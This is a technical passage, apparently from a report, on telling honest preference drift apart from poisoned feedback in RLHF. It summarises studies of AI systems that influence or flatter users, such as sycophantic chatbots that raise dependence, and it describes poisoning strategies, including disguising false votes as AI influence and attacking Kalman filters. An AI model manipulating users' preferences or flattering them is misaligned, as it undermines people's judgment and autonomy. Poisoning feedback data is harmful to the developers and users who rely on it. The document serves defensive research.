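The same thing could happen with length. Suppose a user rates long answers 6 and short ones 4, but gets used to short answers after the first one and rates them 8 from then on. Three long answers get a total rating of 18, while three short ones get 4 + 8 + 8 = 20. A system that maximises total ratings over three or more answers will choose short ones, although the user preferred long ones at the start.

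Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the system can get more reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so only a system that ignores later effects has an incentive to use it.

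When a person's possible reward functions disagree about what the system should do, somebody has to decide which ones count. The paper compares eight answers:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
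| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences evolve | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
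| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Ruling out all unwanted influence can make a system useless, as in Bob's case, where ParetoUD permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final reward objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. They also list RLHF under the myopic reward objective. Neither objective protects a user's earlier preferences.

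### Predicting influence before a release

In this model, influence means any departure from how the person's reward function would have evolved if the system had done nothing. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such departures by training a user model on old logs of the lists of items users saw and the items they chose. The user model predicts a user's next preferences, simulates a choice, adds it to the history and repeats. Running this loop with a new recommender forecasts how users' preferences would change under it.

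One study compared users' initial preferences with the "natural" shifts that occur when a recommender shows random items, and used both as baselines. In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement as users rated it at the time. The same choices scored −0.08 under the users' initial preferences and −1.09 under their natural ones. Adding both of these scores to the training objective lowered engagement to 5.28 but raised the other two scores to 6.21 and 4.57.

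Those results used the true rules for how the simulated users changed. When the researchers used the learned model for training and evaluation instead, it still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it gave the unpenalised one a total score of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A developer relying on such a model could underestimate the harm.

All the users were simulated, in an environment designed to reward influencing them. The method also requires logs from varied recommenders and knowledge of how preferences turn into choices. If every past version of an assistant gave long answers, its logs contain little evidence about how people react to months of short ones. A forecast like this is a good reason to run an experiment, but it can't show what caused a rise that has already happened.

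### What experiments have found

Conversation with an AI can move people's opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. When the model took a side, their opinions moved toward that side, and the shift was larger when the model argued for feminism.

An AI system can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Compared with the non-sycophantic model, the sycophantic one made people feel 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Training on those ratings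 would reward the model for influencing people this way.

Everybody in that experiment talked to an AI, so the gap could partly reflect the other model talking people out of their position. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no chat. Its 1,500 participants stated which way they leaned, then made decisions in areas such as investing, charitable giving and public policy. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With a more sycophantic version, choices were about as far apart as with no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

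Results on political attitudes show a similar split. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, but models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

Longer experiments are closer to the running example. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) was a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Compared with a neutral AI, a sycophantic one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family by 0.19 standard deviations, and lowered satisfaction with their real-world social interactions by 0.20. Effects of this size would matter in a preference feed. If people's taste for brevity follows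 a bell curve centred on indifference, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations towards brevity raises the share choosing the shorter answer from 50% to about 58%.

The best evidence that exposure changes which AI style people prefer comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 people to chat every weekday for four weeks with models that were more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and aimed at forming a bond. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth, because they had tired of the friendly models and warmed to the formal ones. Yet those who had used the friendly models were also more inclined to seek AI companionship, by 5.8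 points. Exposure to terse answers could likewise make people want more of them or grow tired of them, so we can't tell from the direction of the change whether the assistant caused the rise to 58%.

### Isolating the system's effect

An exposure holdout is a randomly chosen group that the developer keeps away from the AI system, or from one version of it. The estimated effect is the change in preferences among exposed people minus the change in the holdout. Random assignment matters because people who avoid an assistant by choice probably differ from those who use it. Both groups should judge the same standard pairs of answers, because if each group judged answers from its own version, a difference in votes could come from the answers instead of the people.

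A holdout measures whether using a version changes what people like. Ordinary A/B tests, such as those OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o rollback, instead measure whether users seem to like the new version.

Some people won't stick to their assigned group. If 90% of the exposed group and 30% of the holdout end up using the new version, a true effect of seven points produces a difference of only 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points between the groups. Dividing that difference by 0.6 recovers the effect on people who use the version because of their assignment, provided the assignment affects them only through that use. But the division also enlarges the sampling error, so the experiment needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision.

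A staggered release gives everyone the new version at different times, in random order. If group A gets it now and group B gets it in four weeks, a news story would change preferences in both groups at once, whereas an effect of the release should appear in A first and in B four weeks later. The comparison works until the last group gets the release, after which a slow effect can cause errors. For example, if B's share rises by five points after its release while A's is still rising by three because of its own, using A as the comparison gives an effect of only two points.

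A dose–response experiment varies the amount of exposure. Kirk and colleagues varied it with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that they could add or subtract in chosen amounts to make the model more or less relationship-seeking. People's desire for future AI companionship peaked at a moderate dose and was lower at the highest one. Comparing only the two extremes would have missed the peak. To test whether an assistant changes people's preference for brevity, a developer could randomly assign versions whose answers are 10%, 30% or 50% shorter. Comparing heavy users with light users is much weaker evidence, since people who already like short answers may use a terse assistant more.

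Comparing model versions is the easiest option because nobody has to give up the assistant, but it misses any effect that the versions share. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a personalised or non-personalised model for five days. Feelings of closeness to the AI grew by about 0.15 points per session, at a similar rate in every group, so comparing the groups gives an effect near zero for personalisation and misses the shared increase. The researchers attribute this increase to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but without an unexposed group they can't rule out other causes, such as people getting used to the survey.

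Comparing users before and after a version change gives even weaker evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that a model trained on people's views repeats those views back to them, and that people mistake this for independent support. They looked for signs of this in 837,989 conversations on a site offering free access to ChatGPT models. They tested whether the trend in the diversity of users' ideas bent suddenly when the site switched to a new version. On their main measure, it bent downward at all three switches they could study. But other measures gave less consistent results, and over the whole year diversity on moral, political and religious topics fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers consider this early evidence and call for randomised trials.

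Users also adapt their prompts to the model, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains. Only the first prompt in a conversation is independent of that conversation's earlier answers. If users of a terse version learn to ask for more detail, their later messages will differ from other users' even if their preferences are the same. This is another reason to compare votes on standard pairs.

### The running example with a holdout

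Suppose 613 exposed trusted raters and 613 unexposed ones vote in each of two waves, with new people each time. The share choosing the shorter answer rises from 50% to 58% among exposed raters and from 50% to 51% among unexposed ones. The assistant's estimated effect is seven percentage points, and the remaining point is drift.

This estimate combines four shares, each with a variance of up to 0.25/n, so its standard error is √(1/613), or about four points. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 14.9 points. The assistant may have caused the whole rise or none of it. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect κ requires

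n = (2.80/κ)²

labels per group in each wave, which is 1,600 for seven points. That makes 6,400 labels altogether, or more than a year's supply at 100 a week.

Cheaper designs exist:

| Design | Labels per group in each wave | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different people in each wave | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Same people and pairs, 32% of answers change | 1,014 | 4,056 |
| Same people and pairs, 12% of answers change | 374 | 1,496 |
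| Randomly assigned groups, second wave only | 800 | 1,600 |

In the last design, the developer can skip the first wave because random assignment already makes the groups alike on average. With 613 labels per group, comparing 58% with 51% gives an interval for the difference of 1.4 to 12.6 points, which excludes zero. The developer must choose this analysis before seeing the data, since trying both analyses and reporting the significant one would produce more false alarms. If the groups aren't randomly assigned, the first wave is essential.

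Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer would further reduce the number of responses needed. If these ratings follow a bell curve and add no noise of their own, about 500 ratings per group would be as informative as 800 votes.

The developer can also use the untrusted feed by randomly keeping 10% of accounts on the old version and having all accounts vote on the same standard pairs. An attacker's accounts should then make up about the same proportion of each group, so false votes raise brevity's share of the vote in both groups by about the same amount and mostly cancel out of the comparison. If the attacker's accounts are 16% of each group, a seven-point effect shows up as 5.9 points. With 2,000 votes a week from the holdout and 18,000 from everybody else, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points if the votes are independent. However, an attacker can check which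 version each account has, and could make poisoning look like AI influence by voting for brevity only from accounts with the new version.

### Spillover and the shortage of unexposed people

People in the holdout can read AI-written emails, work with people who use the assistant, or pick up their habits. This spillover makes the estimated effect too small. In the example, the one-point rise among unexposed raters might be spillover, in which case the assistant caused all eight points. If spillover had raised the holdout by four points, the estimated effect would be four points, and detecting it would take 4,900 labels per group in each wave.

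Assigning whole workplaces or towns instead of individuals keeps exposed and unexposed people further apart. It also reduces precision, because people in the same workplace resemble each other. With 20 raters per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between their votes, the developer needs almost twice as many labels for the same precision.

People with no exposure to any AI model are becoming hard to find. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier. In 2023, 19.4% had never used a language model before the study, but by 2025 only 2.1% described themselves as non-users. At that rate, finding 1,600 non-users would mean screening about 76,000 people, and those found would hardly be typical. Most developers will therefore have to define "unexposed" as not exposed to a particular version of a model.

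Even that kind of holdout tends to shrink as people leave or switch to a competitor's assistant. If the competitor's assistant also gives short answers, the members who use it get much the same exposure as people outside the holdout. The developer should therefore ask members what other assistants they use. It should also set up the holdout before a release, because afterwards it may be too late to find people who haven't tried the new version.

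### Whether induced preferences should count

Even if a larger experiment confirms that the assistant caused seven of the eight points, the votes are still sincere, and people disagree about whether a model should learn from them.

If current preferences count no matter what produced them, then any influence that succeeds in changing preferences is acceptable. Bob's later ratings could be used as proof that the system that converted him serves him well. Supporters of this view argue that the people who prefer short answers now are the ones who have to read the answers, so overruling them is paternalistic. They add that most tastes come from exposure to something, and nobody discounts a love of spicy food because it came from living near a good restaurant.

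Deferring to earlier preferences avoids this, because the system can't have shaped what people wanted before they met it. It also respects people like Alice, who asked her assistant in advance to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. But earlier preferences can be worse. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Under this rule, his therapy chatbot would keep encouraging them. The rule also doesn't always prevent influence. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it.

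People's broad preferences may be stable enough to make this conflict rare. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of people agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, even though they now used AI far more. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited their description when given the chance.

A third view is that a changed preference should count if a legitimate process produced it. Keswani and colleagues would have an AI follow changes that reflect well-considered judgments and ignore some others, such as those made without weighing all the information. Kanwal and Tran similarly ask which kinds of influence support people's agency and long-term interests. This fits how we judge human influence, since we object when a con artist changes someone's mind but not when a teacher does.

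It is hard to decide which changes in preferences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues show that the same set of states, actions and rewards can describe either manipulation or welcome help, depending on how the situation is interpreted. Votes and ratings therefore can't settle the question. Someone has to judge the process that changed the preferences, and a developer judging its own product has an interest in approving it.

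The third view is still the most convincing because the other two ignore how a preference came about, which can be partly tested. Where questions have right answers, a developer can check whether influence made people's answers more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on such tasks by 0.12 standard deviations. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by contrast, people tried to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but no closer to the truth.

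A developer can also test whether the AI's influence depends on concealment. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, includes a condition in which people are told beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds. A developer could similarly tell some users that the new version's terse answers may change their preferences. If only the users who weren't told come to prefer brevity, that is a reason to distrust the preference.

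No answer length is objectively correct, but the developer can test whether people who read the shorter answers understand as much and catch as many mistakes as people who read longer ones. The developer can also describe the change to the holdout group and ask whether they would want it for themselves, since they are the closest available stand-ins for the exposed users' earlier selves. If the holdout group objects and the exposed users approve, their disagreement is like the one Bob would have with his earlier self.

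## Reaching a verdict and updating the model

The developer has to decide what to do with the new votes before the next training run, and the tests may give conflicting results. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and other agencies treats poisoned data and data drift as separate risks with separate remedies. To follow it, a developer must first work out how likely each is.

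### Combining the evidence

In an ambiguous case, the trusted share might rise by 5 points between two waves of 613 labels, with a standard error of 2.86 points. Drift predicts a rise of 8 points and poisoning predicts none. If the sampling error follows a bell curve, the likelihood of seeing 5 points is proportional to

exp(−(5 − m)² / (2 × 2.86²)),

where m is the predicted rise. This is 0.58 for drift and 0.22 for poisoning, so the result is about 2.7 times as likely under drift. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio. Even odds become 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% probability of drift.

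Now the developer finds that most of the extra votes come from accounts opened in the same week. If that pattern is ten times as likely under poisoning as under drift, the odds of drift fall to 0.27 to 1, a probability of 21%.

Both the starting odds and the ten-to-one ratio are judgments. If nine in ten earlier shifts had honest causes, the same evidence gives a 71% probability of drift. If the account pattern is only three times as likely under poisoning as under drift, the probability of drift is 47% when the starting odds are equal. Most developers have seen too few confirmed attacks to know these numbers well, so they should write them down before looking at the results and check whether reasonable alternatives change the decision.

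Multiplying ratios is correct only if the clues are independent once the cause is known. Suppose new accounts dominate the extra votes in 80% of attacks and 8% of honest shifts, and a sudden start occurs at the same rates. Each clue favours poisoning 10 to 1, so multiplying them gives 100 to 1. But honest shifts with many new accounts often follow a product launch, which also makes a sudden start likely. If 60% of those honest shifts start suddenly, compared with 90% of attacks that use new accounts, the second clue contributes a ratio of only 1.5, and together the clues favour poisoning 15 to 1. With the trusted result included, the probability of drift is 15%, whereas treating the clues as independent gives 2.6%.

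It is easy to make a similar mistake with the differential shift test. If the feed rises by 8 points and the trusted share by 5, the 3-point divergence already reflects the trusted rise. Counting both the rise and the divergence as evidence would use the same labels twice and raise the probability from 73% to 88%.

### More than two causes

The developer can add AI-induced preference change as a third hypothesis, which differs from drift in predicting no rise among trusted people who don't use the assistant. The developer then multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here the trusted non-users move by 1 point, also with a standard error of 2.86:

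| Evidence so far | Drift | Poisoning | AI-induced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Trusted users rise by 5 points | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Trusted non-users rise by 1 point | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Accounts favour poisoning ten to one | 1% | 78% | 21% |

Starting each cause at a probability of one third favors the conclusion that the votes are honest, because it raises its initial probability from one half to two thirds.

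Drift and false votes can also each cause part of the rise. If every split between them was equally plausible beforehand, a 5-point rise in the trusted data puts the honest part between about 1.0 and 7.5 points, with 90% probability. There is a 60% chance that honest change explains more than half the overall rise.

The ten-to-one account ratio doesn't apply to this calculation because it compares a full-sized attack with no attack, and a smaller attack would also involve suspicious accounts. The number of one-sided false votes these accounts cast is more informative. About 1,330 a week would fit an honest rise of five points, while 3,200 would leave no honest rise.

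### From a probability to an action

Wrongly adopting the shift may cost more than wrongly ignoring it, for instance because an attacker who succeeds once will come back. If it costs five times as much and p is the probability that the shift is real, adopting has the lower expected cost when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5,

which means p > 5/6, or about 83%. Neither 73% nor 21% is enough. Starting from even odds, the trusted share would have to rise by 5.6 points to reach the threshold, or by about 8 points if the account evidence also favoured poisoning ten to one.

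The threshold depends on how easily the developer can undo a mistake. If a fast rollback makes wrongly adopting a change twice as harmful as wrongly ignoring one, rather than five times as harmful, the threshold drops to 2/3, and 73% is enough.

Whether to adopt the shift also depends on which preferences count. After the first result in the table, drift and AI-induced change together have a probability of 84%, just above 5/6, so a developer would adopt the shift if they accept AI-induced preferences, but not otherwise.

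If the evidence falls short of the threshold, the developer can **quarantine** the votes rather than ignore them, storing them outside the training set until better evidence arrives. The quarantine should cover every vote from the affected period or channel, because setting aside only the votes for brevity would skew the remaining votes towards long answers and prejudge whether preferences had changed. A fixed review date stops quarantine from becoming permanent rejection.

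**More trusted labels** are worth collecting if waiting for them does little harm. Suppose that ignoring a real shift for half a year causes a loss of 1 unit. If the shift is 73% likely to be real, the expected loss is 0.73 from ignoring it and 1.36 from adopting it. Waiting six weeks causes a loss of about 0.23 if the shift is real, or an expected loss of 0.17, so a test that settled the matter in that time would be well worth the delay.

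But six weeks of ordinary labels probably won't settle it. The earlier wave can't grow, so if the trusted rise stayed at 5 points, the later wave would have to grow from 613 labels to about 2,800 to reach 5/6. Asking the earlier raters to judge the same pairs again would usually be quicker.

A **partial update** adopts some of the shift. Whether this makes sense depends on how costs grow. If they are proportional to the size of the error, the best choice is all or nothing, with the same threshold of 5/6. If they grow with the square of the error, the developer should adopt

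8p / (p + 5(1 − p)) points,

which is 2.8 points at 73% and 0.4 points at 21%.

Reducing the weight of the new votes achieves this in the reward model, but possibly not in the assistant's behaviour. A system that always keeps the highest-scoring answer is just as terse at a learned share of 52.8% as at 58%. The smaller reward gap therefore matters only if training penalises departures from the starting model.

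The developer can instead adopt the change only on topics where trusted and untrusted votes agree. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls for this kind of decision about which values to preserve, update or apply only in certain contexts.

**Rollback** means restoring an earlier model after releasing a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It requires a saved copy of the earlier model and a record of which votes trained each version. Developers must also quarantine the suspect votes, or the next training run will bring the problem back. Rollback doesn't restore users' earlier tastes if the assistant changed them, so votes for brevity may continue for some time.

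### Two learning rules that conflict

Two recent versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) build a verdict into training. One assumes that preferences drifted, and the other assumes that somebody flipped labels.

Non-stationary DPO, from Son and colleagues, minimises

−Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(hᵢ),

where hᵢ = τ [log(π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)) − log(π(aᵢ′|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ′|xᵢ))].

Here aᵢ is the answer somebody preferred to aᵢ′ at time tᵢ. The model in training gives answer a the probability π(a|x), the starting model gives it π₀(a|x), and τ controls the penalty for departing from the starting model. The quantity hᵢ is the reward gap the model implies between the two answers. Without the discount factor γ, this is ordinary DPO.

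The guarantee covers a simple class of models with d parameters. It requires data from every time step and a known limit B on how far the ideal parameters move in total. Setting γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)) then keeps the loss in expected reward to roughly

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

for n comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences stay fixed.

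Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the preferred answers to opinion questions moved gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method ranked more than 60% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. When the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's choices to another's, the gap reached 20 points. When preferences did not drift, the method matched ordinary DPO.

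These are good results for data in which the newest labels are correct by construction. In one set of experiments, though, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer may not know. None of the tests included an attacker.

The October 2026 method from Yang and colleagues, as noted earlier, removes or down-weights the K pairs with the largest potential effect on training. It measures that effect with an impact score,

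sᵢ = β × ‖ψ(xᵢ, aᵢ) − ψ(xᵢ, aᵢ′)‖,

where ψ converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numerical features, and β has the same role as τ above. The strict version minimises the average DPO loss without the top K pairs. The soft version gives the pair ranked r among them a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/temperature).

If the attacker flipped at most K of N labels, the strict version's training gradient differs from the clean one by no more than

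bias from dropping pairs + K × δ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest score left in the data. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and a K that is too high throws away more honest votes.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs from Reddit-based preference data. They measured how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attack flipped the highest-impact pairs, the divergence fell from 0.155 with ordinary DPO to 0.018 with the strict version of the defence and 0.064 with the soft version. This is close to a best case, since the defence removes the kind of pair the attack targets.

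The benefit was much smaller against an attack aimed at a chosen target model. With the same extra penalty for moving from the starting point, the divergence was 0.118 for the strict version and 0.130 for ordinary DPO. When fewer labels were flipped, the information lost by dropping pairs could outweigh the protection.

### What each rule does when the other cause is true

Suppose 20 weeks at 50% precede the rise to 58%, and a model only has to learn the share preferring the shorter answer. Discounting brings it to the new share much faster:

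| Weeks at 58% | Learned share, equal weights | Learned share, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 52.7% | 57.1% |

These figures are the same for honest and false votes. Under drift, equal weighting leaves the model more than five points behind after ten weeks. Discounting lets an attacker who poisons the feedback achieve nearly all of the intended change in that time.

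The robust method can make the opposite mistake and erase a real change in preferences. Suppose all the extra votes for brevity fall on the 3,200 pairs with the largest differences in length, where the shorter answer now always wins. An attacker may have rewritten 1,600 votes to produce this pattern, or users may have lost patience with very long answers. If length dominates the impact score, setting K to 3,200 removes all these pairs and returns the share to 50%, which is correct only if there was an attack. If the extra votes are instead spread evenly over all pairs, trimming leaves the share at 58% whether or not there was an attack.

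A different kind of robust loss, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), allows the chance of a flipped label to vary between comparisons. It can also mistake a real change in preferences for labeling errors. If 10% of people used to prefer the shorter answer in a particular pair and 40% do now, randomly flipping 37.5% of the labels would produce the same votes without any change in taste.

Changing the strength of the updates doesn't avoid the conflict. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the damage from an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts each false example. They use these limits to choose settings such as the learning rate and regularisation, which pulls the estimate toward a fixed point. Their analysis assumes that the honest distribution doesn't change. If the fixed point were the old 50% share, a pull strong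 enough to halve an attacker's effect would also halve the response to an honest shift.

More selective forgetting helps with drift but has the same weakness. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that chooses among language models' answers for each user. When a user's rating is unexpected, the system becomes less certain only about the features involved, such as verbosity, and keeps what it has learned about others, such as factual accuracy. With moderate simulated drift, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

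It also reacts quickly, because a single rating supplies 70% of the new value of its running error for that user. A false rating can raise that error as much as an honest one, so reacting quickly helps only if the feedback is genuine.

A developer who can't choose between the two rules could train a candidate model with each, then use current trusted votes to test which better predicts what people want.

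### Guarantees for drift and corruption together

Theorists study a similar problem with bandits, models in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's reward. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with a benchmark. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced a budget C for how much an attacker alters the rewards in total, with a regret guarantee that weakens gradually as C grows.

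*Best-of-Three-Worlds Linear Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Adaptive Regret Bounds* (2023) defines corruption as any departure from one fixed set of losses, so a permanent honest shift of eight points would count as 1,600 units of corruption in every week of 20,000 votes. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that one could instead count the corruption as part of the reward, which would make an attack a change to follow. The mathematics permits either definition, so the developer has to distinguish honest changes from attacks.

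Work on dueling bandits, where the feedback is a comparison between two options, also tends to treat the problems separately. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) tracks changing preferences, while *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) includes a guarantee for fixed preferences with limited corruption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives a result for online RLHF that has one term for ordinary learning and another for flipped labels, but none for drift.

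Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, allow both at once. The true rewards can change every round, and an attacker can alter each observed reward after seeing the learner's choice. With K options, d features and T rounds, regret is at most about

√(dT log K) + dC,

leaving out constants and logarithms. No method can avoid the dC term in the worst case.

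Regret is measured against the best single option for the whole period, scored on the true rewards. Suppose 58% of users prefer long answers for six months, and 58% prefer short ones for the next six. An assistant that always gives long answers and one that always gives short answers would each satisfy 50% of users on average, so neither has any regret, although following the change would satisfy 58%. A model can therefore have low regret by this measure without having kept up with its users.

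The learner must also know C, although an upper limit is enough according to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026). If a learner has no such limit but performs well on clean data, corruption of around √T can force it to keep losing reward at a constant rate. For a million votes, that much corruption is on the order of 1,000 false votes.

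Knowing the attacker's budget helps little if the attack never stops. When an attacker alters 8% of all votes, the dC term adds about 0.08d to the average loss per vote, where d is the number of features. With more than 25 features, this exceeds the largest possible loss in Di and Gu's model, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A guarantee for following change needs a benchmark that moves. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, prove one of about

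√(VT) + k,

where V is the total distance that the best answer moves and k is the number of corrupted rounds, which the learner needn't know. The method flattens the loss for extreme data so that outliers have little pull. It assumes that losses curve upward at some minimum rate, and it measures performance only on clean rounds.

This bound is hard to apply to the running example because the benchmark in each round is the best answer for that round's own data. If each vote is a round, the benchmark jumps between 0 and 1, V grows in proportion to T, and the bound becomes useless. Treating each week as a round makes the benchmark much steadier, but an attacker who supplies 16% of every week's votes then corrupts every round.

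Engineers have long used the Kalman filter to track changing quantities by combining noisy measurements with a model of how the quantity changes. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that tolerates false measurements in just under half of all time steps. It requires that the rules for how the quantity changes are known and that the attacker controls a random set of steps.

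They also prove that the second condition is necessary. Suppose an attacker can corrupt 16% of the measurements over 50 weeks and choose when to do it. The attacker leaves the first 34 weeks alone, invents a plausible path for the last 16, and replaces half the measurements in those weeks with ones from the invented path. The real and invented paths then have equal numbers of measurements, and both move as the model expects, so no method can tell from the measurements which is real. Trusted measurements from those 16 weeks could be used to identify the real path if the two paths are far enough apart.
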